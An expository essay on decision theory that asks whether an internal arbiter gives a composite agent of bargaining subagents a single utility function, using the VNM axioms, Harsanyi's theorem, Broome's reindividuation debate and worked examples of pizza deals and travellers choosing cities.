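# Whether an internal arbiter gives a composite agent a single utility function

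## Subagents, deals and arbiters

A composite agent is an agent whose behaviour results from several parts, called subagents, acting together. Each subagent can be described as having its own goal. For example, the members of a household want different things but end up with one rent contract and one summer holiday. A single person may want both to finish some work and to lie on the sofa, but can spend the evening in only one way. Many composite agents seem to contain an arbiter, a part that settles conflicts among the subagents and holds them to their deals. Economists, philosophers and artificial intelligence researchers have studied when a composite agent behaves as one agent with one goal, and they disagree about the answer.

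A person has ten free hours a week. One subagent, Worker, wants to spend them on work, and another, Rester, wants to spend them on rest. An arbiter divides the hours between them. The case is simple enough to solve exactly once a few terms are defined.

### Why describe one agent as several

People treat groups as agents when they say that a country wants something or that a company is pursuing a strategy. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) notes that some writers, among them Thomas Nagel and Marvin Minsky, have argued that a mind also consists of smaller agents. Under the paper's own behavioural criterion, a group counts as a collective agent when treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what it does.

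A composite agent can have a goal that none of its members has. One example is the actor-critic algorithm, a common design for learning systems. The actor picks actions that the critic will score highly, and the critic adjusts its scores to match the reward that actually arrives. Neither part has maximizing reward as its own goal, but the system as a whole acts to maximize it.

Some preferences fit no single goal, which is another reason to talk about subagents. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, describes an agent who likes either pepperoni or mushroom pizza better than plain cheese, and likes both toppings together best. It will not swap pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni. The agent is not indifferent between the two, since an indifferent agent would swap either way for free. A committee of two behaves exactly the same way if one member cares only about pepperoni, the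 other cares only about mushroom, and either can veto a change. Wentworth argues that committees of this kind, with enough members, can represent any preferences that do not run in a circle.

The same trick works for preferences that depend on history. For example, a traveller might prefer New York to Boston when arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York when arriving from Philadelphia. One splits "New York" into two hidden states by route, and then looks for a committee as before.

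This result shows that the agent's choices can be represented as a committee's, but not that the agent actually contains committee members. Wentworth offers the human case only as a hypothesis, though he would bet that if someone could read the preferences out of a complete brain scan, they would find several negotiating optimizers rather than one.

### What a deal is, and what an arbiter adds

A committee in which everyone has a veto gets stuck. A later essay, *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023), gives the example of two people, John and David, who must share one pizza. From time to time someone offers to swap it for another, and either John or David can refuse. Their utilities are as follows.

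| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes moving from mushroom to anchovy, which would lower his utility from 2 to 1, and David vetoes moving from anchovy to pepperoni, which would lower his from 3 to 2. So they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

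A deal opens it. Before any offers arrive, John gives up his veto on the move to anchovy and David gives up his veto on the move away from it. Whether both gain depends on the numbers: if chances to leave anchovy come up far more often than chances to reach it, David has made a bad bargain. Wentworth and Lorell repair this by letting chance decide whether each promise takes effect, with probabilities set so that the pair can expect as much anchovy as before. All that then changes is that some mushroom gives way to pepperoni, which both of them like. A deal, in this sense, is an agreement among subagents about what the whole will do, now or in later situations. (Wentworth and Lorell go on to argue that deals of this kind turn the pair into a single utility maximizer.)

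John has mushroom when he is offered anchovy, and keeping his word by accepting costs him a point of utility. He signed the deal before he knew which offers would arrive, because it was good for him on average. If nothing holds him to it, he does better on this occasion by refusing.

Ngo (2024), in *Coalitional agency*, raises the same difficulty for goals inside one mind. He treats goals as subagents that bargain with one another and asks what would make their agreements binding without outside enforcement. A later, better-informed version of an agent may come under heavy pressure to drop a commitment that an earlier version made by mistake. Ngo's tentative answer is self-trust, because an agent that breaks its past self's promises has little reason to expect its future self to keep the ones it makes today. He calls the whole picture speculative, and it is unclear whether self-trust is strong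 enough to make the agreements binding. An arbiter is the more direct remedy because it puts the enforcement inside the agent.

The arbiter also has to choose a deal, because there is usually more than one that everyone would accept. Bargaining theory, the branch of game theory that deals with such choices, studies rules that take a description of a negotiation and return one result. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, explains that such a rule can be read as a prediction of what the bargainers will do, or as a prescription to them, "very much like an arbitrator". But a prescription alone doesn't make anyone follow it. For example, someone can draw up a fair timetable on Sunday and, with nothing to enforce it, ignore it by Tuesday. The arbiter of a composite agent needs both a rule for choosing deals and a way to enforce them, and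 it can be good at one and poor at the other.

### Utility functions, lotteries and the four axioms

A utility function gives each outcome a number, such that the agent chooses whatever has the highest expected number. The word "expected" brings in chance. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and it covers far more than gambling. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, gives the example of a Mr. Smith who knows that the toss of a coin tomorrow will bring him either a Buick or a Cadillac. The expected utility of a lottery is the utility of each outcome multiplied by its probability, all added up:

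EU = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ)

Lotteries also give the numbers their meaning. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can't tell from this ordering alone how strong those preferences are. If the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, and we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, then Bangkok must be 3/4.

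John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences allow such numbers at all. An agent's preferences over lotteries fit a utility function exactly when they meet four conditions, the von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) axioms:

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent. Most investors could manage this for two similar portfolios; it is much harder to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty.
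- *Transitivity*: if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. A car buyer who puts B above A for its speed, C above B for its safety and A above C for its looks breaks this axiom, and could pay to trade in a circle and come back to the same car with less money.
- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. Many people say they would never risk their lives for $10, but they will cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, and crossing a street carries a tiny chance of death.
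- *Independence*: mixing the same third option into two lotteries, with the same probability, does not change which of them the agent prefers. Someone who prefers the park to the cinema should also prefer "the park, or home if it rains" to "the cinema, or home if it rains".

People break Independence in a well-known way that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version with 100 numbered tickets. One option pays $2,400 on every ticket. The other pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many people take the certain $2,400. Removing the $2,400 that both options pay on those 66 tickets leaves a 34 in 100 chance of $2,400 against a 33 in 100 chance of $2,500, and many of the same people then switch to the larger prize.

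No utility function can produce both choices. The choice of the certain $2,400 requires

0.34 u($2,400) > 0.33 u($2,500) + 0.01 u($0),

and the choice of the larger prize requires the same inequality the other way round. Whether the people who choose this way are making a mistake is still in dispute. For composite agents the axiom matters a good deal, because Ngo and others doubt that the result of a bargain has to respect it.

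The zero and the unit of a utility function are arbitrary. If u fits an agent's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a. Two travellers may rank every holiday and every lottery over holidays identically, so their choices will not reveal that one would love to go to Cardiff while the other merely dislikes it less than the alternatives. Adding one subagent's utility to another's therefore has no definite meaning without some further assumption.

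### Dividing the ten hours

Suppose Worker and Rester each value x hours at ln x, the natural logarithm of x. Every doubling then adds the same value, so going from one hour to two matters as much as going from four to eight. Both are also cautious, in that they value a coin toss between 2 hours and 8 hours the same as 4 hours for certain, since ½ ln 2 + ½ ln 8 = ln 4, even though the toss gives 5 hours on average.

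The menu is the set of options available in one choice. Here it contains every way of splitting ten hours or less between Worker and Rester. The Pareto frontier consists of the results at which neither can gain without the other losing. Four hours each, with two hours lost to dithering, is on the menu but not on the frontier, because both could have had more. Every split that uses all ten hours is on the frontier, including nine hours to one and five hours each. The frontier therefore excludes waste but doesn't determine how much time each should get.

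The disagreement point is what each subagent gets if no deal is made. In Nash's example of two people bartering their belongings, each keeps what he has. For Worker and Rester it might be a week of half-hearted work and guilty rest that leaves each with two useful hours. A deal that gave Rester one hour would then be worse for Rester than no deal. Kıbrıs calls an agreement individually rational when it leaves nobody below this point. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, use a similar test for membership of a composite agent. A member does not lose by joining if its expected welfare under the group's combined beliefs is at least as high as under its own.

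Weights are the numbers that say how much each subagent's utility counts in the arbiter's choice. Let Worker's weight be w, somewhere between 0 and 1, and Rester's 1 − w. An arbiter that uses the weighted sum gives Worker x hours and Rester the remaining 10 − x, and picks the x that makes

W(x) = w ln x + (1 − w) ln(10 − x)

as large as possible. A little more time for Worker adds to the sum at the rate w/x. The same time taken from Rester subtracts at the rate (1 − w)/(10 − x). As long as one rate is higher, shifting time in that direction raises the total, so at the best division the two are equal:

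w/x = (1 − w)/(10 − x)

Multiplying out gives w(10 − x) = (1 − w)x. The wx terms cancel, leaving x = 10w. Both logarithms flatten out as their hours grow, so this is the only maximum. Worker gets 10w hours and Rester gets 10(1 − w). Equal weights give them 5 hours each, and a weight of 0.7 for Worker gives 7 and 3. If an errand takes two hours out of the week, equal weights give them 4 hours each. The calculation does not use the disagreement point.

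The arbitrary units of utility affect this division of hours. If we multiply Rester's utility by two, so that x hours count as 2 ln x, Rester's preferences don't change, but equal weights now give Worker about 3.3 hours and Rester about 6.7. Weights are meaningful only relative to a choice of units, and calling the 5 and 5 division "equal treatment" assumes that an hour does as much for Worker as for Rester.

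With its weights and units fixed, this arbiter gives the person a single utility function, namely W. The question is how far that carries over to composite agents whose arbiters may work differently, and four tests bear on it:

1. The rule: does the arbiter maximize a weighted sum, or does it bargain, for instance by the Nash rule, which maximizes the product of the subagents' gains over the disagreement point?
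2. The weights: do they stay the same from one choice to the next?
3. The arbiter's interests: does anything besides the subagents' utilities affect what the arbiter chooses?
4. The reach of enforcement: does the arbiter hold the subagents to every deal in every situation, or is there only partial enforcement, which covers some deals or works some of the time?

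## What counts as having one utility function

The claim that a composite agent has one utility function can mean at least five different things:

1. *Histories*: some function of whole histories, meaning everything that happens from start to finish, fits what the agent does.
2. *Ordering*: one ranking of outcomes explains what the agent chooses from every menu.
3. *Lotteries*: the agent's choices among lotteries obey the VNM axioms.
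4. *Weighted sum*: the function behind those choices adds up the subagents' utilities with fixed weights.
5. *Inner goal*: the arbiter contains a stable goal, and that goal causes the choices.

Each claim up to level 4 implies the ones above it in the list. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi gives conditions under which level 3 also implies level 4. Level 5 is stronger in a different way, because it concerns what happens inside the arbiter. An arbiter could have a stable goal that isn't a weighted sum of anything. Two people who agree on every fact about an agent may still disagree about whether it has "one goal" if one means level 2 and the other level 5.

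### Four travellers

Four hypothetical travellers can each spend a weekend in Boston, in New York or at home. Each is a composite agent with the same two subagents. Bostonian values Boston at 1, New York at 0.5 and home at 0, and New Yorker values New York at 1, Boston at 0.5 and home at 0. The travellers differ only in their arbiters. Every choice below shows a strict preference, not a tie.

| Menu | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Dan |
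|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston or New York | Boston | Boston | Boston | Boston |
| New York or home | New York | New York | home | New York |
| Boston or home | home | Boston | home | Boston |
| All three | Boston | Boston | home | Boston |
| Boston, or a fair toss between Boston and New York | Boston | the toss | Boston | Boston |
| Levels that the choices fit | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |

Ada prefers Boston to New York, New York to home, and home to Boston. No ranking runs in a circle, so she fails level 2. Two of her choices are enough to show it: she takes Boston from the full menu, but once New York drops out she stays at home. A cycle or a reversal of this sort refutes level 2. (Some bargaining rules produce such reversals and others never do.)

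Ben ranks the three places consistently, but he prefers the toss to Boston, even though he likes New York less than Boston. Under any utility function, the toss is worth the average of u(Boston) and u(New York), which can't be higher than u(Boston). His preference breaks Independence, because swapping half of his chance of Boston for a chance of New York should make things worse for him, and he thinks it makes them better. A single choice like this is enough to show that an agent doesn't meet level 3.

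Ben's arbiter may want to give both subagents a chance, but Independence can also fail for reasons unrelated to fairness. The essay *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* gives the example of an economy and credits the argument to Scott Garrabrant. Suppose one person in the economy cares a great deal about an event that might happen, and spends money preparing for it. If the event doesn't happen, that person has less money and influence than they otherwise would, so the economy as a whole pursues somewhat different things. The chance of the event has therefore changed what the economy does even when the event doesn't happen.

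Cleo's choices fit a utility function that ranks home first, perhaps because her arbiter dislikes spending money. But both of her subagents rank home last, with a utility of zero, so no positively weighted sum of their utilities can rank it first. Her goal is therefore not a blend of theirs, which refutes level 4.

Dan's choices fit a weight of 0.6 for Bostonian and 0.4 for New Yorker:

Boston: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8

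New York: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7

The toss is then worth 0.75, and home is worth 0. Any weight for Bostonian above one half would fit the table equally well, so testing level 4 on Dan requires a more precise question. Suppose he is indifferent between New York for certain and a lottery with a 7/8 chance of Boston and a 1/8 chance of home. New York must then be worth 7/8 as much as Boston, and only the 0.6 weight gives that ratio. Suppose also that each subagent values Philadelphia at 0.8. Its weighted sum is 0.8, the same as Boston's, so Dan should be indifferent between the two. If he would pay to go to Boston instead, no fixed weights fit his choices, even though those choices may still obey every VNM axiom.

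This test works only if we know the subagents' utilities independently of the choices we want to explain. Otherwise we could make Cleo pass by inventing a third subagent, Homebody, and giving it most of the weight.

The table can't show whether an arbiter meets level 5. One arbiter might store a value for each city, add up the totals and pick the highest. Another might follow a list that a travel agent wrote years ago, which happens to give the same answers. Both would produce the same entries in Dan's column. To tell them apart, we would have to change something inside the arbiter and see whether the choices change. If we raise the stored value of New York and Dan still goes to Boston, the stored values weren't causing his choices.

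### Scoring whole histories

Everyone passes level 1, even Ada. Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* starts with any policy, meaning a complete account of what an agent would do after each possible history. It defines U(h, a) as 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and as 0 otherwise. The agent scores 1 at every step and any other policy scores less, so the agent maximizes U. If we have seen only one history, we can use a cruder version that assigns 1 to that history and 0 to every other. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* applies the construction to a creature that just twitches on the ground, giving it a utility function that returns 1 if it does whatever it in fact does.

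No observation could refute level 1, because we write the function after seeing the behaviour and would have written a different one for different behaviour. For the same reason, level 1 can't support the argument that an arbiter unifies a composite agent. A household with an arbiter maximizes a function of this kind, but so does a household whose members argue about a holiday and never take one.

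The VNM theorem allows this because, as Shah points out, most of its axioms concern lotteries. In a world without chance, the axioms require only that the agent's preferences over outcomes be transitive. If we only ever see an agent choose one history over the others, we can always put that history at the top of a transitive ranking. The axioms start to rule out some behavior once outcomes are coarser than whole histories, because the same outcome can then appear in more than one choice. Ada fails level 2 only because the table counts "home" as the same outcome on two different menus.

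### When is it a different outcome?

Ada could object to that by saying that staying at home when she might have gone to New York is a different outcome from staying at home when she might have gone to Boston. Ben could say that "Boston after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Boston". Both would then have consistent preferences, and if we always accept such replies, levels 2 and 3 become as empty as level 1.

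Sometimes the reply is clearly right. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) retells Amartya Sen's example of a guest who chooses between two pieces of fruit, leaving the other for the host. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple when offered both apples. These choices appear to form a cycle, but nobody would call the guest confused, because taking the big apple and leaving the host the small one is a different act from taking it and leaving an orange.

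The philosopher John Broome asked where this should stop. In *Weighing Goods* (1991) he describes Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains to sit at home would be cowardly. Splitting "home" into a cowardly and an uncowardly version gives Maurice a consistent ranking: home without cowardice, Rome, mountaineering, home with cowardice. But the same method can remove any cycle. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, describes how to do this in general. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, split A into "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C", then rank the first at the top and the second at the bottom. His example of someone whose preferences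 shouldn't be made consistent this way is Herb, an investor who cares only about returns but prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat.

Broome answers that two outcomes count as different only when some difference between them could give a rational person grounds to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier, and ties it to whether the difference makes the outcome better or worse. If staying at home really would be cowardly, Maurice has a justifier. Broome also offers a second version, in which we may split outcomes as finely as we like but rationality requires indifference between any two that no justifier separates. Many decision theorists hold moderate Humeanism, the view that only combinations of preferences can be irrational, never a single preference. Broome argues that either version requires them to give up this view, because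 their consistency axioms forbid nothing unless some individual preferences are irrational.

Mamou replies that the axioms were never meant to do what Broome expects of them. Anyone who applies decision theory to a problem has already assumed that the description of the problem contains everything the agent cares about. Maurice can offer the description with three outcomes or the one with four, but he can't claim that both are complete. He is inconsistent if the first is complete, but not if the second is. Determining which is complete requires a separate theory of representation, which Mamou thinks philosophers have yet to build. So moderate Humeanism survives as a view about preferences under a given description.

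This is plainly right in one respect, since the axioms don't specify the outcomes. But someone who wants to know whether Ben has a utility function still has to decide what to count as an outcome. Broome's principle doesn't settle every case either. Filipović imagines a Maurice who would feel silly staying at home to watch a documentary about mountains after refusing to climb one. To decide whether feeling silly is a justifier, we need to know whether the feeling makes staying at home worse, and for that we need to know whether Maurice may reasonably treat the two evenings as different. Filipović concludes that we should stop splitting outcomes and accept that transitivity is required in some domains and not in others.

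Mamou also discusses James Dreier's reply to Broome. Dreier would ask Maurice whether he cares about the relation between mountaineering and staying at home. If Maurice had never noticed the circle in his preferences, or had noticed it and didn't mind, his preferences would be irrational after all. Mamou finds Dreier's exact test both too strict and too lax, but asking what the agent responds to is a good way to handle composite agents.

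Suppose Ben's arbiter uses Dan's weights and adds 0.2 whenever a fair toss has settled the matter. Boston without a toss is worth 0.8 and the toss is worth 0.75 + 0.2 = 0.95, so Ben's choices now fit level 3. They still fail level 4, unless the subagents care how the decision is made, because the extra 0.2 comes from neither of them. If Ben's arbiter values fairness, he should lose interest when a stranger's whim replaces the coin, even if the odds stay at one half. If he likes the whim just as much, "after a fair toss" was the wrong description, and we shouldn't keep trying new descriptions until one fits.

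### Prediction, exploitation and wants

Level 1 doesn't help us predict Dan's choices, but each later level does. With level 2, an ordering, we can work out his choice from all three places once we know his choices from pairs. With level 3, we can predict his choice between any lotteries over the three places from a single number, the utility of New York on a scale where home is 0 and Boston is 1. With level 4, we can recalculate Dan's choice when a subagent changes, such as when Bostonian stops liking Boston, without watching him make it. Level 5 matters most in new circumstances, since the travel agent's list has no entry for a city that nobody had thought of.

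Whether an agent can be exploited depends mainly on levels 2 and 3. Ada will pay to trade in a circle, like the car buyer who breaks transitivity. Ben can be exploited too if his arbiter looks only at the ticket in his hand. He pays a dollar to swap his Boston ticket for the toss. If New York comes up, he pays another dollar to swap back to Boston, and then he wants to toss again. But if his arbiter values a fair toss at 0.2, New York after the toss is worth 0.9 to him, which is more than Boston without one, so he keeps the New York ticket and has received the fair toss he paid for. AI Impacts makes the same point about airline passengers who buy a round trip. They end up back where they started with less money, but have lost nothing they wanted to keep. Cleo fails level 4, and her subagents do badly out of her arbiter, but no outsider can get her to pay to trade in a circle.

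People disagree about whether an agent's behaviour is enough to determine what it wants. On a behavioural reading, an agent wants whatever it maximizes according to the simplest good account of its choices, so levels 2 to 4, with outcomes fixed in advance, cover all the possible evidence. On a mechanistic reading, an agent wants something only if a state inside it represents that thing and steers its choices, which is level 5. The two readings can differ sharply, as in the actor-critic algorithm, where the whole system acts to maximize reward although neither part has that as its goal.

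The VNM axioms don't settle the choice between them. *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* defines a VNM agent as one that has a fixed utility function and acts on it stably, forever. A commenter on the essay, replying to someone else, notes that the axioms constrain only the shape of an agent's preferences, not how it makes decisions. The axioms also don't guarantee that the preferences will be the same next year. The claim that an arbiter gives a composite agent one goal requires at least level 3, using a description of outcomes fixed before the agent's choices are observed. If the claim is that this goal combines the subagents' goals, it also requires level 4. A claim about what the agent would keep pursuing if its subagents, circumstances or deals changed requires level 5.

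## The argument that an arbiter turns many goals into one

Subagents with conflicting goals often end up with results that all of them dislike, so they have a reason to make deals. A deal maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities if no other deal would make all of them better off. If an arbiter carries out that deal in every situation, the composite agent behaves as though the weighted sum were its utility function, which is level 4 on the list above.

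### Deals remove waste

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but their vetoes leave them, as a pair, with no preference between anchovy and either of these. *Why Not Subagents?* calls this pattern strong incompleteness: the pair prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. No utility function fits this pattern, because it would have to treat each missing preference as a tie. Mushroom and pepperoni would then both be worth as much as anchovy, and so as much as each other, even though John and David both prefer pepperoni.

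Wentworth now thinks that such a committee loses something by its vetoes. He used to think it didn't, because nobody can trade it round in a circle. A version of the pizza case with dice makes the loss easy to count. The pair starts with cheese and gets two offers, each decided by a die: mushroom on a 1, anchovy on a 2, sausage on a 3, and pepperoni on a 4, 5 or 6. The table shows how often they end up with each pizza across the 36 equally likely pairs of rolls, and each person's total utility on the same scale as before, from 0 for cheese to 4 for sausage.

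| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage | David's total | John's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 2 | 18 | 5 | 11 | 97 | 107 |
| Full deal | 1 | 21 | 3 | 11 | 96 | 112 |
| Randomized deal | 1 | 19 | 5 | 11 | 98 | 108 |

The full deal removes John's veto on switching to anchovy and David's veto on switching away from it. David gains an anchovy pizza in one case out of 36 (a 1 followed by a 2) but gives one up in three cases (a 2 followed by a 4, 5 or 6). He is worse off than with no deal, so he wouldn't sign.

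The randomized deal leaves John's promise unchanged but gives David's only a 1/3 chance of taking effect. They roll again when they sign to decide whether it does. On average David now gains one anchovy pizza and gives up one, so anchovy is back at 5. The only change from having no deal is that one mushroom pizza has become pepperoni, which gives each of them one more point.

The same method works with other odds. If the pair would expect more anchovy than before when both promises are certain to take effect, lowering the probability of John's promise can return the expected amount to its original level. If they would expect less, lowering the probability of David's promise can do so. Some probability will restore the original amount because expected anchovy changes smoothly with these probabilities.

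If David's promise takes effect, the pair ranks the toppings sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. If it doesn't, they still have no preference between pepperoni and anchovy, but they now prefer both to mushroom, so a utility function can treat the two as tied. Wentworth and Lorell show that this holds in general. Without strong incompleteness, the options fall into groups, with no preference within a group and a clear preference between any two groups, and numbering the groups from least to most preferred gives a utility function. While any strong incompleteness remains, some further deal would benefit everyone, so a pair without a utility function always has a reason to sign another.

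This gives the pair an ordering, which is level 2. Numbering the toppings 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 fits their swaps, but so does 0, 1, 2, 3 and 100. We can't tell from these numbers whether the pair would choose pepperoni for certain or a coin toss between sausage and mushroom.

Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as an intuitive sketch and list several gaps in it:

- *Short-sighted trading.* John and David look ahead when they sign but not when they trade. They never accept a worse pizza in order to swap it for a better one later, though they should if the neighbourhood is full of vegetarians offering sausage for mushroom. This mixture makes sense if a designer, or evolution, sets the preferences of an agent that then trades without looking ahead. Otherwise the argument has to use what each pizza is worth as a step towards later ones.
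- *Updating.* What a pizza is worth as a step towards others changes as time runs out and as the pair learns who is offering what. The deal then has to be a policy that responds to news, and a fixed ranking of toppings won't do.
- *Differing beliefs.* If John and David disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no probabilities that both find attractive.

Elliot Thornley's proposal to use incomplete preferences to make AI systems easier to shut down prompted the essay. Thornley objects that the essay covers only one rule for acting on such preferences, a veto on any swap that lowers someone's utility at that step. A committee that looked ahead could instead reject any sequence of trades that is worse for everyone than another available sequence. This would avoid the waste and keep the committee's preferences incomplete.

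Wentworth answers that traders seldom know which offers are coming. This seems right about the dice, since nobody holding mushroom after the first roll knows what the second will be. A committee could still compare whole plans for responding to the rolls by each member's expected utility. But if it rejects every plan when another is better for every member, it ends up with a plan on the Pareto frontier, which is enough for the next step of the argument.

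Economists say that a market has a representative agent when a single utility maximizer would behave as the whole market does, and most of them deny that real markets generally have one. If Wentworth and Lorell's pizza argument is right, markets without a representative agent are leaving gains unclaimed. They suggest that either the model holds in the real world or someone could make money by arranging the missing contracts. A third possibility is that the contracts would cost more to write and enforce than they would bring in. The argument establishes an incentive to become one agent, but it doesn't show whether a given household or market has acted on that incentive.

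### Every point on the frontier has its weights

The travellers' two subagents are Bostonian and New Yorker. Each destination is a point on a graph, with Bostonian's utility on the horizontal axis and New Yorker's on the vertical axis. Home is at (0, 0), Boston at (1, 0.5), New York at (0.5, 1) and Philadelphia at (0.8, 0.8).

Lotteries fill in the space between the points. A fair coin toss between Boston and Philadelphia gives Bostonian 0.9 and New Yorker 0.65 in expectation, which is halfway along the straight line between the two cities' points. If every lottery is allowed, the achievable results fill a four-sided shape with a destination at each corner. The shape is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The Pareto frontier is its upper right edge, which runs from Boston through Philadelphia to New York.

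If Bostonian has a weight of w and New Yorker has a weight of 1 − w, the weighted sum is 0.5 + 0.5w for Boston, 0.8 for Philadelphia and 1 − 0.5w for New York.

| Bostonian's weight | Boston | Philadelphia | New York | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.65 | Boston |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Boston and Philadelphia tie |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.75 | Philadelphia |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Philadelphia and New York tie |
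| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.8 | 0.85 | New York |

Every point on the frontier scores highest, or ties for highest, at some weight. For example, a lottery between Boston and Philadelphia ties with both cities at a weight of 0.6.

This is true of any convex set. For any point on the frontier, the results that are better for both subagents lie above it and to its right. None of them is achievable, or the point wouldn't be on the frontier. The achievable results and the better ones are therefore two convex regions that don't overlap, so a straight line can always separate them. This line passes through the chosen point, and its slope gives the weights. A slope of −1.5, like that of the edge from Boston to Philadelphia, means that one unit of Bostonian's utility counts as much as 1.5 units of New Yorker's, which is the ratio of 0.6 to 0.4. Neither weight can be negative, though one of them is zero at the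 far ends of some frontiers.

Without lotteries the result can fail. Suppose both subagents valued Philadelphia at 0.7 and the traveller had to pick a city outright. Philadelphia would be on the frontier, since neither Boston nor New York is better for both subagents. But it beats Boston only if Bostonian's weight is below 0.4, and beats New York only if that weight is above 0.6, so no weighted sum selects it. Allowing lotteries removes Philadelphia from the frontier, because a fair coin toss between Boston and New York gives each subagent an expected value of 0.75.

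Philadelphia maximizes the sum with equal weights whether the arbiter picked it by bargaining, by habit or at random, so this fact is little help in predicting the arbiter's next choice. From a different menu, the arbiter may pick a frontier point that maximizes the sum only with other weights, and then no single weighted sum explains both choices.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955 does give the same weights for every choice, but it starts from stronger assumptions:

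1. Each subagent's preferences over lotteries obey the VNM axioms.
2. The composite agent's preferences over the same lotteries also obey them.
3. Whenever every subagent is indifferent between two lotteries, the composite agent is indifferent too.

It follows that the composite agent's utility function has the form

U = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b,

where u₁ to uₙ are the subagents' utility functions and the other letters are fixed numbers. The weights a₁ to aₙ can all be positive if the composite agent also prefers one lottery to another whenever at least one subagent does and none prefers the reverse.

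The proof begins with the third assumption, under which two lotteries must have the same U if each subagent gets the same utility from both. U therefore depends only on the subagents' utilities. Under the other two assumptions, mixing lotteries averages U and each subagent's utility in the same proportions. Because U is a function of the subagents' utilities that preserves these averages, it must be a weighted sum of those utilities plus a constant.

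Dan, the traveller whose choices fit weights of 0.6 and 0.4, illustrates this. A fair toss between Boston and New York gives each of his subagents 0.75. A lottery with a 15/16 chance of Philadelphia and a 1/16 chance of home also gives each of them 0.75, since each values Philadelphia at 0.8 and home at 0 (15/16 × 0.8 = 0.75). Both subagents are indifferent between the two lotteries, so Dan must be too. The toss is worth 0.75 to him and home is worth 0, so Philadelphia must be worth 0.8, the value his weights give.

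Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the group has a utility function and shows what form that function must take. It doesn't prove that a group of rational agents must act as one rational agent, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. Someone who doubts that the group obeys Independence would find no reason in the theorem to change their mind. The geometric argument doesn't assume that the group has a utility function, but the weights it yields apply only to a single choice. To get fixed weights without that assumption, the subagents would have to make all their choices at once.

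### Carrying out the policy

Subagents can do this by agreeing on a policy, which specifies what the composite agent will do in every situation that might arise. Each policy gives each subagent some expected utility, so it is one point on the plot, and the subagents choose a point only once. If that point is on the frontier, it has a corresponding set of weights, which applies to every situation the policy covers.

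The randomized pizza deal is such a policy, with weights of 2/3 for David and 1/3 for John. These weights make sausage worth 4, pepperoni and anchovy 7/3 each, mushroom 4/3 and cheese 0. The randomized deal follows the best plan for the two rolls, which is to take sausage if it ever comes up, otherwise to finish with pepperoni or anchovy if either comes up, and to eat mushroom only after two 1s. Since pepperoni and anchovy tie, the weighted sum is the same whether or not David's promise takes effect.

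An arbiter that carries out the policy also maximizes the weighted sum at every later step. If a different continuation gave a higher expected sum in some situation, putting it into the original policy would have raised the total, so the original policy wouldn't have been the best one. For example, John would rather keep mushroom when the die offers anchovy, but the arbiter accepts the swap because it raises the weighted sum from 4/3 to 7/3. Someone who started watching at this point would see an agent with one utility function, and wouldn't need to know that it came from a deal between two people.

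A commenter made this argument to Ngo in 2025 about two AI systems that merge. If the expected results of the merger were below the Pareto frontier, both systems would prefer a different merger, so they will aim for the frontier. The merged systems that reach it are those that maximize a weighted combination of the two original utility functions. Bargaining determines which point on the frontier they choose, but at any point the merged system maximizes a single utility function.

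The merger also provides an arbiter that can enforce the whole policy. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list about advanced AI, starts from two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they face ongoing costs because managers don't always act in the owners' interests. Two AI systems could avoid both sets of problems by building a third system to maximize a weighted average of their utility functions and giving it everything they own. They would need to check the new system only while they were building it, which Dai expects to be much easier than proving what program an existing system is running.

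Dai and Tim Freeman developed the idea into a procedure called secure joint construction. The two systems bargain until they agree on a program. They build a machine to run it, and each watches the construction to make sure the other doesn't secretly add anything. Then they transfer their resources to the machine and shut down, so neither is left to break the deal.

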